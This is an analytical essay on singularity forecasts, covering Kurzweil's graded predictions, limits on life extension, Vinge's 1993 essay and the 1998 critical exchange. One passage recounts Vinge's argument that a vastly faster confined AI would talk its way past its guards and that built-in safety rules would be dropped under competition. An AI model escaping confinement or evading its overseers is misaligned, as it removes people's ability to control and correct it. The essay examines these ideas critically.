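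Crewed spaceflight did much worse. Anyone who had extrapolated from the years before the 1969 Moon landing would have expected large lunar bases by the end of the century. Kurzweil can answer that spaceflight is not an information technology. He says the same about razors, which went from one blade to two to four, a doubling that need not continue. His law applies only where the product is information, because storing or moving a bit takes almost no material. This restriction excludes many counterexamples, but it raises a difficulty about the merger, since a human body is not made of bits. Kurzweil answers that medicine became an information technology once biologists had read the genome, and that its progress will therefore change from linear to exponential.

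The neuroscientist David Linden objects that Kurzweil confuses collecting data with understanding them. The cost of sequencing a genome has fallen steeply, while our knowledge of what the genes do has grown slowly. Linden makes the same complaint about the brain. Kurzweil never thought that computing power alone would be enough for intelligence. In 2005 he expected brain scans to supply the rest, with a working model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. The most capable AI systems of the 2020s learned mainly from enormous amounts of text and owe very little to brain scans. If computers do match people by 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, it will be largely by a different method from the one he expected.

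### Seeing past the event horizon

Kurzweil also compares the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, but he thinks we can still reason about life after it, just as physicists draw conclusions about the inside of black holes although nobody has been there. He says growth will remain finite and will only look infinite to people with our limited point of view.

Physicists can do this because they have tested their theory of gravity in many other places, whereas Kurzweil has a set of curves that track quantities. Someone in 1900 might have correctly extrapolated the number of telephones and still had no idea that people would one day use them to shop or find a spouse. At best, Kurzweil's method reduces our ignorance only of outcomes that depend on the price and speed of machines, and it gives us none of the concepts we lack.

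Kurzweil expects the new intelligence to go on representing human civilization, and to be human-like even when it is not biological, because it will grow out of that civilization. This is plausible for a person who replaces her own brain a little at a time and can object along the way, but it is only a hope for a machine that engineers build from scratch. Kurzweil admits that AI could get out of control. To guard against this, he wants people to strengthen liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society. He argues that the machines will reflect our values, but in that case they could also pick up our cruelty.

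### Who grades the predictions

Kurzweil asks people to trust his method because it has worked before. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he made many predictions for 2009, and in 2010 he graded 147 of them himself. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up the 86 per cent that his admirers often cite.

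Outside graders have been much harsher. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on forecasting, divided the same book's predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports that 42 per cent of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", 46 per cent were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. For a separately recruited group of volunteers, the figures were 30 per cent and 57 per cent. In 2022, a software engineer checked Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions and put his accuracy at 7 per cent, but that figure isn't directly comparable because the list also draws on other books.

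Most of the gap comes from how the graders read the wording. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves, citing as an example a jacket with eighteen pockets for gadgets. Most readers in 1999 would not have called a computer in a pocket "embedded in clothing". He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he marked that correct by counting cameras and music players as computers. He marked "essentially correct" his prediction that people would typically have a dozen computers on and around their bodies, counting the printer on the desk and suggesting that each core of a processor might count separately.

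IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* quotes a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to hide in our clothes and surroundings. The article jokes that he would still call himself "technically correct". Armstrong, by contrast, told his volunteers to give ambiguous statements no benefit of the doubt. He asked them to consider what a reader in 1999 would have understood by a statement, and whether that reader could have profited from believing it.

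Kurzweil is also lenient about dates. He had expected a top supercomputer to reach 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion operations per second, by 2009. IBM was then building such a machine to start work in 2012, and he thought this was close enough. In 2002 he bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test by convincing human judges in conversation that it was a person. In a film Kurzweil made, a computer character fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He concedes that Kapor would then win the money, but says his own vision would still have been essentially correct, because his critics think he is wrong by centuries.

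This is a good answer to someone who thinks machines will never hold a conversation. It's a poor defence of dated forecasts, though, since Kurzweil himself writes that he began studying trends because most inventions fail by coming too early or too late for the market. But lateness explains only a little of his disagreement with Armstrong. Without the 12 "essentially correct" predictions, Kurzweil's score would still be 78 per cent, and Armstrong's volunteers had allowed him two extra years.

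Kurzweil's score also depends on how graders divide his predictions into separate claims. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks even though the change he predicted had not happened. Splitting can also lower his score. If he predicts a device and three uses for it, and nobody builds the device, a grader may count one mistake as four.

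Kurzweil complains, fairly in some cases, that his critics pick out his failures and ignore the rest. Armstrong guarded against this by giving each of his nine volunteers the statements in a random order, though they may still have missed products Kurzweil knew about, such as the translation apps that appeared on phones in late 2009. Armstrong calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment, and thinks even a 30 per cent success rate is far better than chance. That is hard to confirm because nobody knows what the chance rate would be. The score counts every prediction equally, whether it was that laptops would become lighter or that telephones would translate speech.

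Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. When 34 volunteers graded 105 of them in the same way, they judged about half to be plainly false. They agreed unanimously on five failures, all about virtual reality or lifelike images of distant people. They thought he had done well in predicting that privacy would remain a major political issue despite strong encryption. A reader who commented on Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil does better on software than on hardware and biology. The difference matters because the 2029 forecast is mostly about software, while the 2045 one also requires bodies to change.

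### How far bodies have changed

In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would be adding more than a year. If that happened and continued, people's remaining life expectancy would grow as they aged. The actual increase at the time was about 0.3 years annually worldwide and about 0.2 in the United States. American life expectancy rose from about 77 in 2001 to about 79 in 2024. Kurzweil now expects the annual gain to pass one year around the end of the 2020s or soon after.

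In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and three colleagues examined death rates in ten of the world's richest and longest-lived populations and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990. They think it unlikely that more than 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men will reach 100 in this century unless doctors learn to slow ageing itself. The longest-lived person on record is still Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122.

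Gains in life expectancy have slowed because rich countries have already prevented most deaths in childhood, when saving a life adds the most years. A doctor who saves a three-year-old from diphtheria may give her seventy-five more years, but one who saves an eighty-year-old from a heart attack gives him perhaps eight. After early adulthood, the risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. A treatment that halved the risk at every age would therefore add only about eight years to life, and a second halving would add about eight more, so medicine has to improve exponentially for life to lengthen at a steady rate.

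For an ageing person's risk of death to stop rising, doctors would have to halve death rates at every age about every eight years, a fall of 8 or 9 per cent a year. Rich countries have rarely sustained a fall of more than about 2 per cent a year. Olshansky's study does not rule out the faster rate, because it excludes the case in which doctors slow ageing, as Kurzweil expects them to. But the historical trend in lifespan counts against him, so the prediction has to rely on treatments that nobody has yet shown to work in people.

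Brain implants are closer to the technology his merger would require. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which restore some hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve. Neuralink put its first implant into a paralysed man in January 2024 and reported two years later that 21 people were taking part in its trials. The first participant moved a computer cursor by thought at 8 bits per second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy. Neuralink's engineers scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse. In a 2023 study at Stanford University, Francis Willett and colleagues decoded the attempted speech of a woman who could no longer speak clearly, at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in normal conversation. These results are valuable for the patients, but they restore only part of an ability that other people already have, and nobody has yet used an implant to think or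 communicate better than a healthy person can.

Parents who use in vitro fertilization can also choose among their embryos by genetic score. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that picking the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add on average about 2.5 centimetres of height, or about 2.5 points of IQ. American companies now sell such rankings, and some promise larger gains. Even a gain several times the 2019 estimate would leave the child well inside the normal human range.

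Germline editing, which changes genes that a child can pass on to her own descendants, might do more over several generations. The known cases are three children in China, whom the scientist He Jiankui edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. He announced the birth of the first two in 2018, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Human generations are also so long that editing embryos can contribute almost nothing to the merger Kurzweil expects by 2045. A child born in 2027 with the best genes anyone could design would turn eighteen that year.

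None of these changes would make anyone posthuman by Bostrom's definition. Machines have changed much faster. The IBM supercomputer that Kurzweil was waiting for came into use in 2012, and by 2024 the fastest machine was about a hundred times faster on the standard test. Over the same twelve years, American life expectancy fell during the Covid pandemic and recovered, rising overall from 78.8 to 79.0 years. Machines have also quickly become better at conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with the language model GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor has stricter rules, including two-hour interviews, but his date of 2029 looks much less eccentric than it did in 1999.

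Bodies change slowly partly because researchers have to test treatments on them. An engineer can discard a faulty chip and try another the next day, but a doctor can't experiment on a patient this way, and it may take decades to show that a drug slows ageing. Kurzweil expects researchers to avoid this delay by testing treatments on computer simulations of the body. That may help a great deal, particularly if AI systems do the research. But somebody has to check a simulation against real bodies before doctors can rely on it, and no existing simulation reproduces forty years of ageing.

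Progress in machines is therefore weak evidence that humans will merge with them. If AI becomes superhuman in the next few years and bodies remain much as they are, the first minds to outgrow human limits will be machines that were never human. Transhumanists who hoped to become posthuman would then need those machines to be willing and able to help them.

### The charge that this is religion

A forecast in which people escape death on a known date reminds many readers of Christianity. The philosopher John Gray says it resembles myths in which a great event interrupts history and transforms the world. The science journalist Adam Becker also makes the religious comparison at length in *More Everything Forever* (2025), describing the futures popular in Silicon Valley as an ideology of technological salvation. He thinks wealthy men believe in these futures because they promise an escape from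 death and every other limit, and excuse the pursuit of unlimited growth.

Such critics can cite much of what Kurzweil has written and done. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs and calls the last "The Universe Wakes Up". He writes that evolution moves towards greater knowledge, beauty, creativity and love, and that people have always described God as having these qualities without limit. He concludes that freeing our thinking from biology is a spiritual undertaking. He has also kept boxes of his late father's papers, hoping that a computer can one day use them to recreate his father.

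Some scholars have read transhumanism as an extension of the Christian story of apocalypse and salvation, with a better world arriving once machines have replaced the human species. The anthropologist Farman finds this reading inadequate because it overlooks what is new in the movement, including its technologies and the kinds of people it produces. He prefers the approach of Jon Bialecki, who studied Mormon transhumanists and says that the two systems of belief "rhyme". Mormons and transhumanists both talk about raising the dead and about people becoming gods, and some Mormons have built on this similarity. Farman also points to a secular ancestor, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French Enlightenment philosopher who described human progress in ten epochs and gave God no role in any of them.

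Farman's own complaint is that transhumanists value only the kind of intelligence a computer can reproduce, and treat its spread as the purpose of the universe. This seems a stronger criticism of Kurzweil than the comparison with Christianity. If the purpose of the universe were more computation, we could be confident that Kurzweil's curves would continue despite any obstacles. Otherwise, they will continue only as long as engineers find successors to today's chips and somebody pays for them. The forecast of cheaper computing doesn't depend on such a purpose, but Kurzweil's confidence may come partly from believing in one.

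The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) replies to Becker with great hostility in *The penalty of Adams*. He says little about religion and mainly attacks Becker's logic and politics. He accuses Becker of holding that superintelligent AI is impossible while demanding strict regulation to stop companies from building it. A sensible person, he says, does not buy insurance against vampires. But someone can consistently oppose an attempt that he expects to fail. If a company cut down a forest to fuel a perpetual-motion machine, its neighbours could object to losing the forest without believing the machine would work.

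Ćirković has a better argument against judging future technology by today's plans. He imagines a Sumerian engineer who knows only stone wheels and concludes that lands without the right stone will always have to import wheels. In the same way, he says, Becker judges a settlement on Mars by what Elon Musk currently wants to build. Ćirković is right that this proves little about what later engineers could do. But his argument also counts against Kurzweil, since people who can't rule out a technology from present designs can't predict when it will arrive either.

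The essay also reviews a book by the critic Adam Kirsch, who groups transhumanists with environmentalists who would welcome a world without people. Ćirković replies that most living transhumanists do not think human extinction is necessary or desirable. This matters for the comparison with the apocalypse, in which the old world has to end. He adds that new forms of life need not destroy older ones, noting that bacteria flourished after more complex cells evolved. These are very broad groups of organisms, and he might also have considered the other human species that were alive when ours appeared, all of which are extinct. He comes closest to discussing religion itself in a footnote, where he complains that Kirsch quotes St Paul's promise that "we shall be changed" only in connection with traditional beliefs about the end of the world, and ignores its place in the cultural roots of transhumanism.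 He seems willing to accept that transhumanism's ancestry is partly religious.

Accepting it would hardly weaken his case, because a belief can have a religious origin and still be true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like the creation story in Genesis, but studying Lemaître's faith could not have shown them whether he was right. In 1965 two radio astronomers reported a faint background of microwaves that a hot, dense beginning would explain, and most cosmologists came to accept that the universe had begun that way.

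The origin of a belief affects how much we should trust the people who hold it. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, so he badly needs medicine to advance as fast as he predicts. If he would believe in the merger whatever the evidence, his confidence is not evidence about whether it will happen. He grades his own predictions generously, which is a reason to suspect him of this. But his generous grading is not evidence against a drug that slows ageing, and if somebody develops one, doctors will have to test it on people regardless of whether they believe in the Singularity.

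## Vinge's essay of 1993 and the image of an event horizon

Vernor Vinge, a novelist who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, was less confident than Kurzweil that we can see past the Singularity. He thought curves like Kurzweil's would be useful until minds greater than our own arrived, but of little use after that. He argued this in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993.

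### From faster simulation to discarded models

Vinge begins with four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large network of computers, together with its users, might wake up. The links between people and computers might become so close that we could reasonably call the users superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge takes the number of routes as a reason for confidence, but he says the first three depend largely on better hardware. If hardware stopped improving, all three could therefore fail together.

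Vinge expects progress to become much faster once minds greater than ours drive research. He says that because we can try things out in our heads, we solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. For example, a person who expects a cold winter can sew a coat in a day, while a species needs many generations to evolve thicker fur. Machines that ran such simulations much faster than brains would open a gap as wide as the one between us and "the lower animals". They could also design better machines at shorter and shorter intervals, as Good had argued. Vinge concludes that we will reach a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

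The last step of Vinge's argument is the weakest, because the comparison with natural selection supports only a claim about speed. A faster mind, such as a sped-up upload, need not be beyond our understanding. Vinge saw this problem, so he relied on "strong superhumanity", a difference in kind that he admitted is hard to describe. His main evidence that our models would fail for such a mind is the gap between humans and animals, a comparison that critics attacked in 1998.

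Vinge was not consistent about how much of our understanding would fail. In *Technological Singularity*, the version for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge (1993) wrote that we must discard "our old models". This may be only a stylistic edit, but it is a weaker claim, because people can discard old models and find better ones, as physicists did with the atom in the 1920s. In *The Singularity*, the writer Stewart Brand (1999) quotes the stronger claim from Vinge's fiction of the 1980s, that the new models are "beyond our intelligence".

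Vinge also argues that if the singularity can happen, nobody will be able to prevent it. Advances in automation bring such economic and military advantages that a country which banned them would only ensure that someone else got them first. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge asks you to imagine being a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly than you do. You would have a year to prepare for every half-minute of theirs, and he has little doubt that you would find some "helpful advice" that set you free. He thinks rules built into the machine would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competition would favour the dangerous models. These forecasts concern people before the singularity, so they are consistent with his view that forecasting fails after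 it.

### Minds that copy and merge

Vinge expects strongly superhuman minds to communicate at whatever rate a task requires, including rates far higher than human speech or writing allows. They could copy parts of themselves, merge with one another, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. Even an immortal person would have to change, because a mind that stayed the same size would come to resemble a "repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. A mind that kept growing might feel little kinship with the person it had once been.

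Vinge concludes that this era would be too different "to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds with slow links between them. Suppose a woman borrows money and then makes two copies of herself. One copy steals a car, then merges with the original woman and the other copy. It isn't obvious who owes the debt, or how a judge could punish the thief without punishing two innocent people.

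Lawyers already answer questions like these about companies. When two companies merge, the new one normally takes on the debts of both, and a court can often make it pay for what one of them did earlier. Some moral judgments do not depend on the number of minds. If a merged mind is in agony, that is bad whether it counts as one mind or three. Vinge has good reason to think we would need to rework our ideas of guilt, promises and property, but that is a much smaller change than abandoning the ideas of good and evil.

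Vinge expects some ethics to survive. He cites Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which says to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you, though he admits it's hard to say what a superior would gain by following it. The rule would matter a great deal in the future he finds scarier than extinction, in which minds of roughly human ability survive as parts of larger ones. Some might only process signals. Others might be very like people, but so single-minded that we would now put them in a mental hospital. He notices that his happiest future, in which minds merge and know one another completely, looks a lot like the one he fears.

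### Starting the avalanche

Vinge thought the singularity was unavoidable, but he said that we have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". Small early actions might make it less harmful, though he conceded that the right ones may not be clear. He proposed *intelligence amplification*, which means using computers to raise human ability instead of building minds from scratch. He suggested letting teams of humans and programs enter chess tournaments, designing networks that make groups more effective than their members, and giving people access to computers away from their desks. He had hoped to conclude that this route was clearly safer, but he could not. Amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite", and they would retain an aggression left over from evolution that a newly built machine might lack.

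Setting initial conditions requires more foresight than Vinge seems to allow when he writes of discarded models. A ski patroller who sets off an avalanche on purpose can't predict where each lump of snow will stop, but she knows that snow slides downhill and which road lies below, so she can close the road first. Without such knowledge, she would have no reason to choose one way of starting the avalanche over another. Vinge must therefore think that some links between our choices and their distant results will survive the change. He mentions a possible link when he hopes that people will become their own successors, so that the memory of their origins tempers any injustice.

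### The singularity and the horizon of a black hole

Vinge's 1993 essay uses the image of a shock wave in a moving gas and never mentions a black hole or an event horizon. The black hole comes from a short piece he wrote for *Omni* magazine in January 1983, a few months after he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the passage, which describes a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Vinge added that a novelist writing about a time more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

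Other people applied the image of an event horizon to Vinge's idea. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools, and according to a page on the forum LessWrong, he called Vinge's school "the Event Horizon". *FAI FAQ draft*, a text posted for comment, credited the phrase to Vinge's 1993 essay, but a reader pointed out that the essay doesn't contain it.

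In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. The function 1/*x* has one at zero, because 1/*x* grows without limit as *x* shrinks towards zero from above. In physics, general relativity gives an infinite density at the centre of a black hole, which physicists usually take to mean that the theory fails there. A black hole's event horizon is a boundary some distance out from the centre. Nothing that crosses it can return, not even light, so nobody outside can receive a signal from within. But the theory still works at the horizon. An astronaut falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special as she crossed, and a physicist could calculate beforehand what would happen to her.

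Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, nevertheless thinks the horizon explains the idea best. He writes that we cannot foresee what follows a singularity, just as we cannot look into a black hole from outside. An event horizon is remarkable in space because no signal reaches us from beyond it, but no signal reaches us from any future date either. Forecasters therefore rely on models, and they need to know whether those models will still hold. Vinge's claim requires our models to fail, and in a black hole our physical models fail at the singularity rather than at the horizon.

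The other feature of a horizon, that there is no way back, applies more easily to a society. Once farming had fed populations too large to live by hunting, people could not give it up without mass starvation. But people can know what comes next even when they cannot go back, as a man who has stepped off a diving board knows he will land in the water.

Brand applies the horizon to groups within one society. He imagines some people riding each new technology over it "into invisibility" while others lag behind and can no longer make sense of the world. This changes the idea a good deal, because the two groups are alive at the same time and can talk. For example, a grandmother who has never used a computer can ask her grandson what he does all day. Brand also worries that people may come to admire haste if they think of the world a few decades ahead as unknowable instead of merely unknown. He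 offers no evidence that this has happened, but someone who believes that planning is impossible has less reason to stop and plan.

When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's ideas on a transhumanist mailing list, Michael Lorrey proposed that the singularity is an ordinary horizon, which recedes as we approach. If our intelligence grew along the way, we would see further but never arrive. Vinge agreed that it might look this way to a person who became greater than human, but he preferred "singularity" because "horizon" suggests that the same traveller continues the journey. A child grows from a four-cell embryo, but he found it odd to say that the embryo has reached a new horizon.

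### Doublings that add up to four years

In one model of progress the singularity is literally mathematical. It comes from an essay that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, and the blog post *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity* quotes its opening. Suppose that computers double in speed after every two years of research, and that machines as able as people take over the research. Two years later they are twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, and the one after that takes three:

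2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The total never passes four years, however many doublings there are. If *t* is the number of years since the machines took over, their speed at each doubling is 4/(4 − *t*) times their starting speed. They are twice as fast after two years, four times as fast after three, and eight times as fast after three and a half. They would be about a thousand times as fast a day and a half before the four-year mark, and about a million times as fast two minutes before it. At four years the formula has no value, just as 1/*x* has none at zero. Real machines would fall behind the formula before then, since no signal can cross a chip faster than light. Kurzweil's exponential curves, by contrast, remain finite at every date.

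The result requires each doubling to take the same amount of work. If each took 50% more work than the last, the intervals would be 2 years, 1.5, 1.125 and so on, adding up to eight years. If each took twice as much work as the last, the extra work would cancel the extra speed, so every doubling would take two years and there would be no singularity.

A blog post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, offers evidence that progress gets harder. Over more than thirty years, the ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line, although computing power and the performance of algorithms both grew exponentially. But the rating scale understates this progress. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one, so when a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating an old opponent grow exponentially.

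Finney and colleagues record that the economist Robin Hanson called Yudkowsky's example the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, and then compared it with history. If the doubling time depends on how much thinking humanity does, it should have shortened as the population tripled after 1930, but it had not. If it depends on how many people do research on computer hardware, the growth of that profession should have shortened it. Hanson believed it had not, but he asked whether anyone had the figures. He did not expect doubling the number of researchers next year to halve the doubling time.

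This is good evidence that more researchers do not bring proportionally faster progress, but weaker evidence about faster researchers. Two engineers may duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. One engineer who thinks twice as fast avoids both problems, though she would still have to wait for the factory. Yudkowsky later came close to Hanson's view of the present industry. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he considers giving Intel's engineers much older or much newer computers, and guesses that the usual doubling time of eighteen months would change by only a month or so.

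He also told Hanson that the example was meant to illustrate positive feedback and was not plausible as an actual scenario. In 2001 a reader calculated from it that progress would become infinitely fast in March 2004. Yudkowsky replied, in *Re: The Dazzle Effect*, "that was a metaphor, not a projection", and pointed out that the doublings could start only once machines matched human researchers. The reader's mistake was understandable, since the original passage had used specific numbers to arrive at 2021. Yudkowsky still thought machines would probably take off within a couple of weeks of reaching human level, mainly through better software and additional hardware.

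### Musk, Altman and the years to 2030

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, traces the event horizon image from Vinge's 1983 piece to the heads of today's AI companies. In February 2025 Elon Musk said that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity". That June Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." His essay then forecasts the next few years, so he keeps the idea of a point of no return but drops the claim that we can't see beyond it. In July 2026 he said that we were now in the singularity, but he described a continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, so this version also leaves out Vinge's break in history.

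Altman's claim to be past the point of no return is also hard to test. An astronaut cannot tell from any local measurement that she has crossed an event horizon, because the horizon's position depends on what happens later. But the comparison fails in a way that matters for policy, because an astronaut inside the horizon cannot stop falling, whereas companies can stop training a model. Klainerman mentions that the chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has called for slower development of the most advanced systems. That call would have little point if the companies had no choice.

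Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right about the first date, and as of October 2026 a little over four years remain before the second. He also wrote that if it was never going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could no longer handle the complexity of their designs. The clock speeds of single processors did stall in about 2005, but engineers used more processors in parallel and total performance kept rising. Vinge never treated the event as certain, and his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2007 talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

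Machines have come much closer to what Vinge predicted. Klainerman reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a machine-made solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and followed it on 6 October with hundreds of manuscripts in many branches of mathematics. He warns that the significance of these announcements depends first on whether the proofs are correct, though he accepts that many are. If the main results hold up, machines have done mathematics that the best people had tried and failed to do. Vinge did not say in how many fields a mind must surpass us to count as superhuman. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires almost all fields, which a set of proofs cannot establish.

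Klainerman doubts that any system has begun to improve itself in the way Vinge's argument requires. He grants that some programs now improve parts of their own machinery, such as AlphaEvolve, which has changed algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. But people still set the objectives, and he sees no sign of self-sustaining acceleration. He compares building a self-improving system to making a living cell from simple chemicals, where researchers have produced many of the parts but cannot get them to sustain one another. The comparison is not very close, because AI engineers start from systems that already work.

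He also asks what score a machine could have maximized that would have led it to invent calculus. Natural selection favoured our ancestors only for leaving descendants, yet it produced people who could invent calculus, such as Newton. So a simple measure of success can produce minds that invent new concepts, although in our case it took an extremely long time.

Vinge's date therefore looks much more reasonable than it would have ten years ago, and his claim about models has had its first small test. Mathematicians can read the new proofs and check them for mistakes, because the machines wrote them in the language of existing mathematics.

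## The exchange of 1998 on whether posthumans are unknowable

In 1998 Robin Hanson invited 34 scientists, novelists and futurists to criticise Vinge's idea of the singularity. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that people had discussed the idea thousands of times but had rarely kept to one topic long enough to examine it. Thirteen of those invited wrote comments. Vinge answered them all, and an open debate followed on the Extropians mailing list from 6 to 20 September. Vinge was used to people doubting that a machine could equal a human mind, but in his reply he remarks that these critics objected most often to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

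### Fast change, superintelligence and unpredictability

Bostrom complained in a comment that writers used "singularity" for at least three things, which he defined. *Verticality* is a time when technology develops extremely fast. *Superintelligence* is the creation of artificial intelligence that surpasses people. *Unpredictability* is a time beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what we can deduce directly from physics. Bostrom thought that Vinge believed in all three, but that Unpredictability might not hold even if the other two did. A 2013 anthology reprinted his comment alongside those of the novelist David Brin and others.

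Very fast change can be predictable. In Germany in October 1923, prices doubled every few days, and people could foresee that their banknotes would soon be worthless. Max More argued that superintelligence would not necessarily bring very fast change, because a superintelligent machine would still need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, and he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He made an exception for a world that already had advanced robots and molecular manufacturing, since a machine could use these to change things without waiting for people.

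Unpredictability is a much stronger claim than the other two. As Bostrom pointed out, it means that we cannot gain knowledge of the world after the singularity, whatever we do. We would then have no reason to try to bring the singularity about in a good way, because we could not predict the results of any of our actions. He also thought the claim created "a mental block" in people who might otherwise have worked on the subject.

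This doesn't show that the claim is false, since an unwelcome claim can be true. People who know nothing about a posthuman future have no reason to prefer one way of reaching it to another, but they can still choose not to pursue it. Vinge had also argued that nobody could prevent the singularity, which would rule out that choice. Anyone who accepted both of his claims would have nothing left to decide, although Vinge still recommended safer ways to begin.

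### A future that runs on tracks

Bostrom thought we could predict some things beyond the singularity with reasonable confidence, including that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a good fraction of the speed of light. Vinge had suggested that we see no sign of alien civilizations because those that have passed through a singularity are too strange for us to interact with. If Bostrom is right about expansion, we should notice such civilizations taking over stars, however strange their thinking. Vinge conceded in his reply that self-destruction would explain the lack of signs better than the singularity does.

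Bostrom did not say why a superintelligence would expand. The usual argument is that more matter and energy are useful for almost any purpose. A being might be content with very little, but if there are many civilizations, only one has to want more for expansion to happen.

Bostrom then suggested a way to predict much more, which he called the *track hypothesis*. He argued that people will build or become the first superintelligences, so they should be able to influence these beings' values. The beings will have technology powerful enough to make the world fit those values. Bostrom also thought it a mistake to expect any sufficiently intelligent being to revolt and pursue some worthier goal, since at most human minds work that way. To predict where the world will end up, one would therefore need to know only what the makers will value. Each plausible value corresponds to an *attractor*, a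 state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. Once events are on the track towards one of these states, they will continue until they reach it.

If the hypothesis is right, we are like the passenger who has told a good taxi driver where to go, but we might still know little about the destination. Bostrom says that it could be hard to work out what arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure, and that we could not imagine how such intense bliss would feel. He accepts that in this sense posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. So even with the hypothesis, we could predict outcomes only in outline, and we could not judge from the inside how good the resulting lives would be.

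It also requires the makers to succeed in giving a machine their values. In 1998 Bostrom thought they would unless they made "a serious mistake", but he later decided the task was much harder. If they failed, the future might still follow a set course, but nobody could discover which one by studying the makers. Bostrom says that nothing about intelligence would prevent a superintelligence from having the goal of turning the universe into park benches, though he finds it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build one. But someone might build one by accident, for example if a parks department rewarded a machine for providing more places to sit.

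Yudkowsky already worried about this in his own comment. He thought the words in an instruction could change meaning as a machine developed, so that a machine told to serve humans might come to count robots as humans. He concluded that programmers should impose no goals and let a superintelligence work out for itself what was good. This proposal, which he later abandoned, also relies on a prediction that posthuman minds would discover the good and act on it.

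The hypothesis is simplest if one value wins everywhere. If several independent beings competed, Bostrom expected economics to predict some of what they did. Two beings have a reason to trade if each owns something that the other values more, even if we don't understand why they want it. In his comment, Yudkowsky asked whether there would be conflicting goals, limited resources or even more than one being after the singularity, and Bostrom also suspected that there might not be several competitors. But there will be either one being or several, and we can think about both cases.

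Mitchell Porter, another of the critics, suggested doing so by collecting all the scenarios anyone had described, finding the questions on which they differed and drawing a grid with one axis for each question. Any empty cell would be a kind of future nobody had yet explored. Three yes-or-no questions give eight futures, and ten give 1,024. The grid cannot show how likely any future is, but a government could use it to look for a precaution that would help in most of them.

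### Whether people are like goldfish

Hanson objected that Vinge's comparison of people with animals places minds on a ladder, with each unable to understand anything about those well above it. In his view, a goldfish fails to understand us mainly because it cannot form abstract ideas at all. Our ancestors crossed an important boundary when they acquired a general language that could express a vast range of claims. He thought that even very stupid computer programs could grasp almost anything explained to them in enough detail.

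On this view, a mind's ability to understand another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds. Hanson admitted that the best account of posthumans may require concepts that nobody has developed yet. But he saw little reason to think that we couldn't develop those concepts ourselves or have them explained to us. He cited quantum computers, which researchers had come to understand quite well after only a few years of serious work.

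The writer Damien Sullivan made a similar case with computers. A machine with 16 megabytes of memory can handle problems too big for one with 4 kilobytes, but both are general computers, while a wristwatch is a different kind of thing. Sullivan thought minds much larger and faster than ours might exist, but he considered belief in another gap like the one between the watch and the computer a matter of faith. He expected that an open-minded person could understand anything a posthuman could do, "given time and data".

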